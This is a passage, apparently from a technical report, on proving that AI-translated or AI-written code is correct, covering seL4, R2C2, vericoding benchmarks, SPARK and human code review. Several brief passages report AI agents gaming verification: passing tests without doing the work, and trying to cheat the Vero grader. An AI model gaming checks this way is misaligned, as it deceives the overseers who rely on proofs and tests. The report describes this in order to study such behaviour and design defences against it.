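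The seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, is a good example of the method in high-assurance software. Its developers had already written more than 200,000 lines of proof to show that its C code matched a specification. But computers run the machine code that a compiler produces, and a compiler mistake could make that code behave differently from the C code they had verified. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) extended the proof from the C code (about 9,500 lines) to the machine code (11,736 instructions).

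They had tried Leroy's verified compiler, CompCert, but its mathematical model of C differed from the one in the seL4 proofs. It also produces slower code than the usual compiler, GCC, according to Spinale (2025), in *seL4's Binary Verification Story*. Sewell and colleagues therefore let GCC compile the kernel and checked the result. Their tools turn the C code and the machine code into flow charts in one simple language, then compare them function by function. For each pair, the rule is roughly:

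```text
if    the inputs match and the C function makes no error,
then  the outputs match and the machine code makes no error
```

An SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of formulas, then searches for an input that breaks the rule. If it proves that none exists, the pair passes. When one function calls another, the tool assumes that the old and new versions of the called function match, and checks that pair separately. The tool handles long loops by induction, as in the hexagonal example.

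This worked for every function covered by the earlier proof at GCC's first optimisation level. The tool could not handle some functions at the second level, which seL4 normally uses, and system calls are 15–20% slower at the first level. The check also leaves out 600 lines of assembly code and the instructions that control hardware directly.

A proof tool needs maintenance too. By September 2025, seL4 and GCC had both changed so much that Spinale was rebuilding the tool, and part of the new version was still unfinished. A team that relies on proof instead of reading a port has to plan for this maintenance, because each release needs a new check.

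### Refinement as a subset

The formal definition of refinement treats a program's behaviour as a set of traces. A trace records one possible run: the inputs the program received, the outputs it produced along the way and the final result. If Beh(P) is the set of all traces of program P, the port refines the original when:

```text
Beh(port) ⊆ Beh(original)
```

Every trace of the port must also be a trace of the original. The earlier C program that printed "left" and "right" in either order has two traces, and its Rust port has one of them:

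```text
Beh(original) = { (left, right, 3), (right, left, 3) }
Beh(port)     = { (left, right, 3) }
```

The port is a refinement of the original, but the original isn't a refinement of the port.

The same definition covers undefined behaviour. If an input triggers undefined behaviour in the original, the original's set contains every possible trace for that input, so it includes whatever the port does. Refinement therefore puts no requirement on the port for a password that overflows its buffer in the original.

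### Proofs that follow loops up to a limit

Bounded model checking turns a program into one large formula and gives it to a solver. A formula can't contain a loop, so the tool copies the loop's body a fixed number of times. With a limit of 14, the tool checks every input for which the loop runs at most 14 times, but it misses any error that first appears in the fifteenth iteration.

The tool can also check that no input needs more rounds than the limit, which Yang and colleagues call an unwind check. If this check passes, the result covers every run the harness allows. This may be enough for a controller whose loops all run a fixed number of times, as a loop that reads eight sensors does. Without the unwind check, it is unknown how many runs the tool left out.

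Yang and colleagues built VERT, which compares two Rust versions of a program to avoid comparing two languages directly. It compiles the original to WebAssembly, a low-level format that web browsers can run, and a rule-based tool turns this into Rust that is faithful but almost unreadable. The model checker then compares that version with the readable one from the language model. Yang and colleagues reported that 42% of the programs passed with Claude 2, but they had turned off the unwind checks. Hassnain later found that none of the released proofs reached the step that compares the two versions, so the 42% is not evidence that those ports were correct.

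### Running a program on symbols

Symbolic execution runs a program on a symbol, such as x, in place of a number. At each branch, the tool follows both sides and notes the condition for each. The earlier function that limits a valve's opening has two paths:

- If x > 100, the result is 100.
- If x ≤ 100, the result is x.

A port that uses Rust's built-in `x.min(100)` gives the same two results under the same conditions, so the functions agree for every x. But each branch can double the number of paths, so thirty independent branches in a row give more than a billion, and loops add more.

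*RustAssure* describes a system that applies this method to single functions. One bug it found was in a port of a C function that decodes UTF-8 text. Given the bytes C2 and 41 (in hexadecimal), which aren't valid UTF-8, the C function reports an error and outputs the first byte, C2. The port reports the same error but outputs 02, a half-decoded value, because the translator left out one assignment. The library's tests checked the error code but not the byte.

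The system doesn't prove equivalence, however. It draws each symbolic result as a graph and counts the edits needed to turn one into the other. Two formulas that always give the same number can have different graphs, so a difference may be a false alarm. A match doesn't guarantee correctness either, because the system gives text and list arguments a fixed length of 100 elements and stops each function after 180 minutes. In the tests, it ran 72% to 96% of the Rust instructions, depending on the program and the model that translated it.

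*Heimdall* reports stronger results for eBPF programs, which run inside the Linux kernel. Both versions of a program are compiled to eBPF bytecode and executed symbolically, and a solver searches for any input on which their return values, stored data or emitted events differ. For 109 of 115 programs, the solver showed that no such input exists. Including translation, each program cost an average of $3.04 and took an average of 17.7 minutes.

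These proofs assume that every call to a kernel function succeeds and that memory the program never set contains zero. The assumptions let the port handle failures that the original ignored, which is usually an improvement, but they also mean that the proofs don't compare what the programs do when a call fails. Anyone using this method for a controller would have to test or read the error handling separately.

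When the two versions differ, a language model decides whether the port or the original is wrong. If it decides the original is wrong, the process stops and a developer can look at the case. The developers found nine bugs in the C programs this way, and the projects that maintain those programs have fixed eight. One was in filetop, a monitoring program that copied 4,096 bytes for each filename, however short the name was, and so exposed up to about 4 kilobytes of neighbouring kernel memory. All nine programs had passed the kernel's own safety check. If the process had only required the port to match the original, it would have preserved these bugs.

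Size was the main obstacle. The developers could verify only parts of three programs and could not verify another three at all, because the analysis ran out of time or memory. One of the partly verified programs, which caches network data, has only 526 lines.

### R2C2: a proof without a limit on loops

In November 2026, Kim and colleagues presented R2C2, which proves that a Rust port refines its C original however long the programs run. They had to solve two problems. Existing mathematical models of C and Rust describe behaviour in different terms, so nobody could directly compare their sets of traces. The two languages also store the same data differently.

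They solved the first problem by compiling both programs to LLVM's intermediate language, a simple language that Clang and the Rust compiler both produce on the way to machine code. A mathematical model of this language already existed for Rocq, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

For the second problem, they describe data by an abstract value that both programs share. Their main example is a function that looks for duplicates in a list of numbers. With changed names, the C version is:

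```c
bool has_duplicate(const int *items, size_t count) {
    int copy[count];
    memcpy(copy, items, sizeof copy);
    sort(copy, copy + count);
    for (size_t k = 1; k < count; k++)
        if (copy[k - 1] == copy[k]) return true;
    return false;
}
```

The port does the same job in the usual Rust style:

```rust
fn has_duplicate(items: &[i32]) -> bool {
    let mut copy = items.to_vec();
    copy.sort();
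    copy.windows(2).any(|pair| pair[0] == pair[1])
}
```

Both copy the list, sort the copy and compare each number with its neighbour. But the C copy is a plain block of memory, whereas the Rust copy is a `Vec`, a small record that holds a capacity, a length and the address of a block elsewhere. Comparing the two byte by byte would be pointless. The proof instead tracks the list that both represent. For the input [3, 1, 3], the programs go through these steps:

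| Step | C program | Rust program | Shared list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the input | Address and count | Address and count | [3, 1, 3] |
| Copy it | Plain array | `Vec` | [3, 1, 3] |
| Sort the copy | Array in order | `Vec` in order | [1, 3, 3] |
| Compare 1 and 3 | k = 1, continue | Pair at position 0, continue | [1, 3, 3] |
| Compare 3 and 3 | k = 2, return true | Pair at position 1, return true | [1, 3, 3] |

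The proof does this for an arbitrary list. After the copying step, both copies represent the same list as the input. For the sorting step, the proof uses a description of each language's `sort` function as returning the same numbers in sorted order, so both copies still represent the same list.

The proof for the loops needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every round. Here, the invariant is that the C program is at index k when the Rust program's pair starts at position k − 1. Both programs then compare the same two numbers. Either both stop with the same answer, or both move on by one and the invariant is true again. This argument doesn't depend on the length of the list, so it covers lists of any length. If the list is too long for the C program's stack, the C program's behaviour is undefined, so the proof doesn't have to cover that case.

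### Letting AI agents write the proof

Such proofs used to take experts a great deal of work. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs for CompCert are eight times as long as the compiler. R2C2 uses AI agents and ordinary software to write the proofs. One agent matches the arguments of the C function with those of the Rust function, for example pairing C's `items` and `count` with the single Rust argument `items`. Ordinary software then generates the theorem and the parts of the proof that are the same for every port. A second agent writes the rest of the proof, and Rocq checks it.

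This avoids the main weakness of the repair loops described earlier, in which agents passed tests without doing the work. The second agent can edit only its own proof files and can't weaken the theorem. R2C2 also rejects any proof that adds an assumption or marks a step as "admitted", which would make Rocq accept the step without proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues more generally in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

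Rocq doesn't check whether the theorem is the right one, though. Suppose the original takes a width and then a height, and the port takes them in the opposite order. If the first agent pairs them by name, the proof may succeed, but any caller that still uses the old order will get wrong results. A person also has to choose the restrictions on the inputs, such as "n is not negative". Kim and colleagues did this by hand for each program. The pairing and the restrictions take up only a few lines, so a reviewer can read them even when the port and the proof are too long to read.

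If the agent decides the theorem is false, it must supply an input on which the programs differ. R2C2 runs both programs on that input and rejects the input if the model of the C program reports undefined behaviour.

### What R2C2 proved and where it failed

Kim and colleagues tested R2C2 on 519 C programs from VERT's benchmark, which a recent OpenAI model had translated into Rust. They also ran VERT and the system from *RustAssure* on the same ports:

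| System | Accepted the port | Reported a difference | Gave no result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| R2C2 | 486 | 26 | 7 |
| VERT | 158 | 132 | 229 |
| RustAssure | 147 | 74 | 298 |

VERT reported a difference in 120 ports that R2C2 proved correct, and all 120 were false alarms. In 65 of them, VERT had called the function with invalid inputs, such as an array and a length that didn't match. Most of the others arose because VERT required identical outputs where refinement allows them to differ.

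R2C2 took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91 per port on average, not counting the seven failures. Half of the ports took 13 minutes or less, but one with three nested loops took more than five and a half hours and cost $44.31.

Three of the 26 reported differences were real errors in the ports. In one, the C program stores the length of a text in a 32-bit integer. If the text has 4,294,967,299 characters, the stored length wraps round to 3 and the program processes three characters. The port also gets a length of 3 and makes room for three characters, but then goes through the whole text and stops with an error when it runs out of room. A tester would need a text of more than 4 gigabytes to find this error.

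The other two errors concern running out of memory. When this happens, the C function `calloc` returns a null pointer, which the program can check, whereas the Rust port stops. Kim and colleagues suggest that users who consider this acceptable could assume that memory never runs out. That assumption is reasonable for a desktop program, but for a device that must keep running, it would hide a potentially dangerous difference.

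The remaining 30 ports were neither proved correct nor shown to be wrong. R2C2 reported false differences for 23 of them because it compares the compiled programs, not the source code. In 20 cases, the cause was an integer overflow, which C leaves undefined. One program creates a table with `sum + 1` columns. If `sum` is already the largest possible integer, the C standard allows any result, but Clang compiled this to an ordinary addition that wraps round to a negative number, and the port didn't match that result. The other three came from reading past the end of a row in a table.

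These false alarms are still useful. Each one gives a specific input for which the original program has no defined result, and someone has to decide what a safety-critical port should do with such inputs anyway.

R2C2 couldn't handle the last seven ports. Four used data structures that refer to others of the same type, as linked lists and trees do. The other three used a type of return value, a compiler attribute or a Rust language feature that R2C2 doesn't support. The first limitation affected only four of 519 cases, but it is more serious in real software, where lists and trees are common.

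The 94% success rate probably won't carry over to other software. The programs averaged 13.3 lines, and the longest had 154. Kim and colleagues also chose which library functions and data types to support by looking at this benchmark.

They therefore also tried a real program, the reference software for the QOI image format, which is 312 lines of C. R2C2 proved the port's functions for reading and writing image files correct in 12.6 and 7.0 hours respectively. The proof matches each operation that opens, reads or closes a file in the port with the same operation in the original, so a port that read the whole file at once, where the original read it in pieces, would fail even if it produced the same image. The model of C files also leaves out buffering, the temporary storage that C uses to reduce disk operations.

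### What the proof takes for granted

A proof in Rocq is only as good as the definitions it starts from. Rocq's core, which checks the steps, is fairly small and has many users. The other definitions have had much less use:

- **The model of LLVM's language.** If it describes an instruction wrongly, Rocq can accept a proof about programs that don't exist. R2C2 also has to replace one kind of unspecified value that the model leaves out. Kim and colleagues argue that this is sound for most ports in safe Rust, and they checked the affected programs by hand.
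- **The descriptions of library functions.** R2C2 includes 25 from C and 49 from Rust. It assumes that the Rust descriptions are true of the real library. Since Bae's team found memory errors in Rust's core and standard libraries, that is a real risk.
- **The compilers.** The proof stops at the intermediate language, and a compiler still has to turn the port into machine code. Sewell and colleagues cite a study that found 325 previously unknown defects in 11 C compilers. A check like the one for seL4 could close this gap, but someone would have to build it for the compiler and processor in question.

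R2C2 turns off several compiler optimisations to make the two programs easier to compare. A product compiled with different settings will have different intermediate code from the code in the proof, so the safest course is to make the machine code from exactly the files that Rocq's theorem describes.

Bugs turn up in the code that a proof leaves out. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, which is both a proof assistant and a programming language. The runtime is the supporting code that Lean programs need to run.

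### Timing, concurrency and hardware

A refinement proof covers a program's running time only if time is part of the trace, and none of these systems includes it. *Heimdall* ran ten of its proved ports alongside the originals, 100 times each. The outputs matched in all 1,000 trials, but one port took on average 1.89 times as long as its original, and another took 0.44 times as long. The proofs don't cover memory use either. The Rust version of `has_duplicate` requests a new block of memory for its copy, while the C version uses the stack.

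Concurrency is harder because the proof has to cover every order in which threads can take their steps. The seL4 proofs mostly avoid the problem, since the kernel runs on one processor and switches interrupts off during most operations. *Heimdall* compares the number of atomic operations (those that can't be interrupted halfway) in each version, and acknowledges that this is a rough test. A port could have the right number and use one in the wrong place. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes a tool under development in DARPA's TRACTOR programme that is meant to verify ports of concurrent C programs, using the same family of LLVM models as R2C2.

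Sewell and colleagues also leave out "volatile" accesses, the reads and writes that a C program uses to control hardware devices. In a port of a motor controller, these accesses may be the most important part of the code. A proof could include them as events in the trace, as R2C2 does with file operations, but someone would first have to describe how the device responds.

Finally, a refinement proof can't reveal faults that the port shares with the original, like the one in the Ariane 5 software. Finding those requires a proof against a separate, correct specification.

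### How far this is from a million lines

The cost of the AI models is no longer the main obstacle. R2C2's benchmark cost an average of about 22 cents per line of C. At that rate, proofs for a 535,000-line C program, the size of Bun's original, would cost about $117,000, less than the $165,000 that translating Bun would have cost at list prices. The QOI functions took about twice as long per line as the benchmark programs, but even at that rate, 64 agents working in parallel could cover half a million lines in about three weeks.

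That calculation depends on a large program being just many small ones, which is rarely true. Functions in a large program share data, call each other in cycles and rely on conditions that other functions set up. A person or agent has to write down those conditions before each function can be proved separately. Both seL4's check and the RustAssure system work function by function, and *Heimdall*'s developers plan to do the same because analysing whole programs takes too long.

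The style of the port makes a large difference to the proof. A literal port like Bun's keeps the same functions in the same places, which provides natural points at which to compare the two programs. If the translator reorganises the code into better Rust, many of those points disappear. A team that intends to prove its port correct may therefore do better to translate literally, finish the proof and then improve the code, checking each change against the version it has already proved.

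People would still have a lot to review. R2C2 left 33 of its 519 ports for a person to examine, 26 with a reported difference and seven with no result. At the same rate, a program with 20,000 functions would leave about 1,270 to examine, and people would also have to check the assumptions behind all the others. The real share would probably be higher, because large programs contain more of the lists, trees, threads and device accesses that R2C2 can't yet handle.

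## Proving AI-written code against a written specification

Some AI-written programs have no original to be compared with, and some originals are too faulty to copy. A proof then needs another definition of correct behaviour, such as a formal specification, which states what the program must do and is written in a logical language that a computer can process. People write the specification or approve one drafted by an AI model. An AI model then writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a proof checker accepts or rejects the proof. If the specification is right and the checker is reliable, nobody has to read the program.

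Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with a proof that it meets its specification to handwritten code with bugs. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026) presents a prototype, built with Microsoft Research, for teams that want to work with such proofs. The team discusses and signs off the intended behaviour, an agent writes the code, and Verus, a prover for Rust programs, checks the proof. Tests cover what a proof can't. The aim is for people to spend their time deciding what the software should do instead of reading every line.

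### A specification for sorting

Even a simple function is easy to specify badly. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, lets a developer require that a list of numbers come out in order:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
```

The input is the list `a`, the output is `b`, and `|b|` is the length of `b`. The `ensures` line gives a condition that must hold when the method finishes: if position i comes before position j, the number at i is no larger than the number at j. A model could meet this condition with a single instruction:

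```dafny
b := [];
```

An empty list has no numbers out of order, so Dafny accepts the program. The obvious repairs don't go far enough either. For the input [3, 1, 3], each extra condition below rules out the previous wrong output but allows another:

| Conditions on the output | A wrong output they still allow |
|---|---|
| It is in order | [] |
| It also has the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
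| It also contains only numbers from the input | [3, 3, 3] |
| It also contains every number from the input | [1, 1, 3] |
| It also contains each number as often as the input does | None |

The last condition makes the three before it unnecessary, and it fits on one line because a Dafny multiset records how often each item occurs:

```dafny
ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A model might now write an insertion sort, which starts with an empty list and inserts the numbers one at a time. The proof has to show that inserting a number x into an ordered list keeps the order and adds only x:

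- If the list is empty or x is no larger than its first number, the program puts x in front. The result is in order and contains the old numbers plus x.
- Otherwise the program keeps the first number in front and inserts x into the rest. By induction, that shorter insertion is correct. The first number is smaller than x and no larger than anything else in the list, so the whole result is in order.

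Dafny checks this argument, so a reviewer only has to understand the two `ensures` lines and decide whether they are enough.

Two sorting programs can meet the same specification and still differ in ways that matter. To sort a million numbers, insertion sort can need about 500 billion comparisons, while a faster method needs about 20 million. The order of equal items can also matter. If the list contains cockpit alarms sorted by urgency, pilots may rely on equally urgent alarms staying in order of arrival. A specification that covers only urgency would allow the program to reorder those alarms, and someone who knows how pilots use the list has to notice the omission.

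### How well models write proofs

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses "vericoding" to mean writing both a program and its proof from a formal specification. The study tested nine models on several thousand specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. A model usually had five attempts at each specification and saw the prover's error messages between attempts.

| Language | Tasks solved by the best single model | Tasks solved by at least one of the nine |
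|---|---:|---:|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 27% |

Dafny and Verus use an automatic solver for most of the reasoning, whereas a Lean proof has to spell out more of the steps. Bursuc and colleagues also note that a person working in Lean sees the proof's state throughout, while the models saw it only after each attempt.

Agents that work with Lean's feedback do much better. *Eureka* (2026) compares results on VERINA, a set of 189 Lean tasks. General-purpose models without feedback solved between 10.6% and 19.6%, even with 128 attempts at each task. Agents that revised their work in response to Lean's messages all solved at least 84.7%. One of them, Aleph Prover, scored 100%, but that score doesn't separate tasks where it proved a program correct from those it proved impossible.

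*AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, November 2026) tested agents on 159 existing Rust programs with handwritten specifications. Software translated each program into Lean, so the agents had to write only the proof. Claude Opus 5.5 proved 73.0% of the programs correct, compared with 18.9% for GPT-6 Sol and 3.8% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 5.5 succeeded with 89.2% of the smaller programs, which averaged 87 lines, but with only 50% of the larger ones, which averaged 289 lines.

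Proofs of this kind have become cheap. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that agents using Opus 5.5 typically spent six or seven minutes and about a dollar on each programming-contest problem. It also warns that a model asked for a Verus proof may have seen the answer, because the benchmark's proofs had been public since May 2026. No Lean proofs of these problems existed, so the agents had to find them. Harder code costs more, and *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates a few dollars per line for cryptographic programs in Rust.

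### Proofs of larger programs

Whole projects are harder because their proofs depend on each other. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 minutes for each of 43 projects, which had 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications but finished only 27 projects. The number of finished projects is more relevant for safety-critical code, since a single unproved specification may hide a dangerous bug. The unproved specifications were also mostly the hardest, and the grader rejected 14% of them because the agent had tried to cheat.

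In five cases an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one that met the same specifications. Ye and colleagues found them correct but less efficient. In a controller with a deadline, the lost efficiency could cause a fault that the proof doesn't cover. None of the projects involved concurrent or time-dependent protocols, so the results are little evidence of how agents would handle those.

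Larger efforts have succeeded with more time and human guidance. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. An agent wrote the specifications under human guidance. Other agents then proved that the code met them, and Lean accepted a proof only if it matched the approved specification. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody has to read. People do have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that the result depends on. The proofs apply to the unmodified code as the processor runs it, so they don't depend on the compiler.

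A specification can also come from existing test code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs started from fuzzing harnesses that developers had already written for those libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that, for inputs under 64 MB, the programs exit normally without a crash, memory error or failed assertion.

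This saves people from writing a new specification, but the resulting one is weak. Unless the harness contains assertions about the results, a library that returned without doing anything would satisfy the specification, like the sorting function that returns an empty list. *Pre-QED* (2026) adds that such a proof covers only the calls the harness makes, so a program that calls the library differently gets no guarantee.

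### SPARK contracts and GNAT Foundry

SPARK is a version of the programming language Ada for programs that need proofs. The company AdaCore sells tools for both. SPARK leaves out features that make proofs difficult, such as unrestricted pointers. According to Communications of the ACM, SPARK functions can't have side effects, so the order in which a program evaluates them doesn't matter. They therefore can't behave like the C program that could print "left" and "right" in either order.

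Developers attach a contract to each function. A precondition states what the caller must guarantee, and a postcondition states what the function guarantees in return. The conversion that led to the loss of the first Ariane 5 could have had this contract:

```ada
function To_16_Bit (V : Long_Float) return Integer_16 is
  (Integer_16 (V))
with Pre => V in -32_768.0 .. 32_767.0;
```

SPARK's prover, gnatprove, tries to show that V is within the range at every call. If it can't, someone has to add a check or write down an assumption about the rocket's velocity. That assumption would have been true on Ariane 4 but false on Ariane 5, and the proof would still have passed if nobody had updated the assumption. But it would at least have been visible to anyone comparing the code with the new flight path, whereas the Inquiry Board found no trace of the engineers' reasoning in the code. A proof that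 the unit met its specification would not have helped, because the specification required the unit to shut down after an error.

AdaCore distinguishes several levels of proof. At Bronze, a program has no uninitialised variables. At Silver, it also can't have run-time errors, such as an index outside an array. At Gold, each function is also proved to compute what its contract requires, and at Platinum the proof covers every specified property. AdaCore recommends Silver for most safety-critical migration projects. Drug pump software proved to Silver can't crash from a run-time error, but it could still calculate the wrong dose.

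In November 2026, AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* presented GNAT Foundry, a product in which AI generates the code and SPARK proves it. AdaCore, the vendor, uses the slogan that it "proves every line". A buyer would need to know which properties of each line the tool proves, because a program could have every line proved at SPARK's Silver level and still do the wrong thing.

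AdaCore tried using AI agents to translate part of OpenUxAS, a C++ program for coordinating uncrewed aircraft, into SPARK. The automatic translation worked, but the automatic proof got "not very far". OpenUxAS had neither rigorous requirements nor thorough tests, so there was little to base contracts on.

SPARK proofs need upkeep, as seL4's did. Embedded Computing Design's *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* warns that a new version of a prover may fail to complete an old proof, even though the code is still correct. Small changes can also break proofs, and the cause can take a long time to trace.

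### Bugs in verified software

The 2011 study that found 325 defects in C compilers included Leroy's verified compiler, CompCert, in its tests. The study used Csmith, which generates random C programs and compares how different compilers translate them. The tests found errors in parts of CompCert that the proof didn't cover. In the part it did cover, about six years of processor time spent on testing found no wrongly translated code, although the other compilers had many such errors in the corresponding part. This is strong evidence that proof prevents bugs, but only in the code it covers.

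In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about three verified distributed systems, which run across several computers. By testing the systems and reading their code, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Most occurred where proved code met unproved code, for example where a system relied on assumptions about the network or the disk. In a controller, the equivalent is the code that reads the sensors and drives the motors. A person reviewing a verified program should start there, because the proof has covered the rest.

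A compiler can introduce errors that neither a proof nor a careful reading of the source code can reveal, so researchers have also fuzzed Dafny's compiler. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes this work but expresses some doubt that bugs in verification tools are very dangerous in practice.

Fuzzing a verified program also takes little effort and tests the assumptions behind its proof. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified program that checks proofs inside the Linux kernel. Its developers gave about 64 million altered proofs to this program and to an unverified counterpart. The verified program never crashed or misused memory, while the fuzzer found five bugs in the unverified one.

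Sometimes the proof is about a slightly different program from the one that will run. *AutoSpec* replaces floating-point numbers, which the computer rounds, with exact ones. Adding 0.1 ten times gives exactly 1 in exact arithmetic but 0.9999999999999999 in 64-bit floating point, so a test for whether the total equals 1 fails on the computer. Most of the integers in *AutoSpec* also have no upper limit, so the proof couldn't reveal an overflow like the one in Ariane 5. Li and Wang made these simplifications to concentrate on whether the algorithms were right. For a controller, someone would have to prove or test the rounding and the number ranges separately.

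*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports that AI agents proved 22 functions of a C decompression library memory-safe. The proof tool couldn't handle the unusual control flow of one function, so the proof covers a rewritten version of it. Anyone who ships the original needs additional evidence that the two versions behave alike.

### Specifications recovered from old code

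Few old programs have a formal specification. An AI model can write one by reading the code, but then it may describe the code wrongly. Tadesse, d'Amorim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Source Code*, measured how much gets lost. They had models describe 300 short C programs in structured English and then write Rust programs from the descriptions alone. These specifications were not formal, so no prover was involved. The results with the stronger model, GPT-5.2, were:

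| What the model saw when writing the Rust program | Tests passed |
|---|---:|
| C code only | 98.6% |
| Recovered specification only | 86% |
| Recovered specification only, after repair | 95.3% |
| C code and repaired specification | 98.3% |

To repair a specification, the model wrote a new C program from it and ran the program's tests. If any failed, the model revised the specification, up to three times. The same tests later judged the Rust programs, so 95.3% is probably too high. Tadesse and colleagues point out that a specification can pass this check and still contain errors in cases that no test covers.

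Recovered specifications did have advantages. Rust programs written from them had about a sixth as many "unsafe" blocks as those translated directly from C, because the model didn't imitate the structure of the C code. A specification is also shorter than the program, so an expert is more likely to notice a wrong rule.

A formal proof doesn't help if the same model misreads the old code once and uses that misreading in both the specification and the new program. Suppose an infusion pump stores its rate in tenths of a millilitre per hour and divides by ten in another file, which the model overlooks. The model then specifies:

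```text
volume in millilitres = rate × hours
```

The AI writes a program that follows this formula, and the proof passes. With a stored rate of 25, the new program delivers 100 millilitres in four hours, but the patient should receive 10.

Running the old pump software on one such input would reveal the mistake. A team that recovers a specification should therefore run the original on many inputs and check that the specification accepts its outputs. But if the original has a bug, a specification recovered from it will turn the bug into a requirement. When the specification and the original disagree, someone has to find out which is right, preferably from a source other than the code, such as a clinical protocol or the manual.

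It also helps to have someone else write the specification from the requirements without seeing the code. Two writers are less likely to make the same mistake, although an ambiguous requirement could still mislead both.

### Testing a specification

Weak specifications are common enough to need a systematic search. In a random sample of tasks that models had solved, Bursuc and colleagues found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had been poorly translated from another language. The proofs for these tasks were valid, but they didn't prove what the task setters had intended. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specifications and models have become the bottleneck as AI makes proofs easier to produce.

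The simplest way to test a specification is to try it on examples. For the input [3, 1, 3], a specification for sorting should accept [1, 3, 3] and reject [], [3, 3, 3] and [1, 1, 3]. A script can generate many wrong outputs by altering correct ones, much as mutation testing introduces bugs into a program. If the specification accepts a wrong output, something is missing from it.

A prover can search for such gaps without examples. If each input should have exactly one correct output, the prover can try to show that any two outputs the specification allows for the same input are equal. This proof fails if the specification only requires the output to be in order, because [] and [1] both qualify. It succeeds once the multiset condition is added. A specification can pass this check and still be wrong, since one that mistakenly sorts numbers from largest to smallest also allows only one output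 for each input.

Specifications often fail to state what must stay the same. In an example from *Vero*, a bank ledger's specification says that if an account doesn't exist yet, creating it must give it a balance of zero. That rule alone would also allow a program that deletes every other account first. A reviewer can look for such omissions by asking what each operation must leave unchanged. For a motor controller, the answer might include the emergency stop and the other motors' settings.

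A specification may also require too much. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a formal proof that no program could meet a specification, or that several specifications contradicted each other. This exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. Such a proof can't show that a specification matches what people want, so Ye and colleagues still reviewed all 2,705 specifications by hand.

When software translates a program into a prover's language, the translation needs its own test, because otherwise a proof could be about a program that behaves differently from the one in use. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) ran each Rust program and its Lean version on the same inputs, and kept only the 2,045 of 2,356 problems that passed every stage.

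People need to control later changes to a specification, just as they do changes to tests. In the liblzma project, agents could propose such changes, but a person had to approve each one before it took effect.

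## Code review by people and by other AI models

Before AI models wrote code, teams usually checked it by testing it and having a second person read it. A team that skips human review for a port needs to know how many errors a reader would have found, and whether other AI models can find them instead.

### How many errors people find by reading

The most rigorous kind of reading is the formal inspection, which Michael Fagan of IBM described in 1976. A small team studies the code in advance and then goes through it together, while one member explains aloud what it does. Steve McConnell's handbook *Code Complete* (2004) brings together measurements from industry:

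| Method | Typical share of defects found | Range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Formal code inspection | 60% | 45–70% |
| Informal code review | 25% | 20–35% |
| Unit testing | 30% | 15–50% |

Formal inspection finds about twice as many defects as unit tests but still typically misses four in ten. These figures come from human-written code, and errors in a port can be harder to see. Most of Bun's known regressions came from Rust code that looked the same as correct Zig code.

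People find less when they hurry. Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk (2009) studied programmers who reviewed their own work on a training course, and found that reading at 200 lines an hour or less caught more than half of the defects. Jason Cohen's study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco (2006) put the limit higher. When reviewers went faster than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases, and they also became less effective after 60 to 90 minutes. Cohen's company sells review software, and reviewers may have gone faster through code that had fewer defects to begin with. Still, 400 lines an hour is a generous assumption for careful reading:

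```text
1,000,000 lines ÷ 400 lines an hour = 2,500 hours
```

Ten people who each read for four hours a day would need about three months to read the Bun port. At $100 an hour they would cost $250,000, compared with about $165,000 for the models that wrote it. An aircraft manufacturer could afford that. Keeping up would be harder, because Bun's agents wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute, as much as 195 people can read at 400 lines an hour each. A review also applies to only one version of the code. Krieger threw away two complete ports before keeping the third, so a team that had read the first two would have wasted that work.

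Attention is another problem when errors are rare. Bun's 19 known regressions amount to about one for every 53,000 lines, so a reader would have come across one every 130 hours on average. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for objects in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading code is a different task, but a reader who has found nothing for two weeks is also likely to miss more errors.

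Most reviews today are less formal than Fagan's. A programmer submits a set of changes, called a pull request, and one or two colleagues comment on it. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird (2013) found that developers and managers at Microsoft said they reviewed code mainly to find defects. But when the researchers sorted 570 review comments by subject, only about one in seven concerned a defect, usually a small logic error. The largest group, 29%, suggested improvements such as clearer names. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) likewise concludes that most of the problems people fix during review affect how easy the code is to change later.

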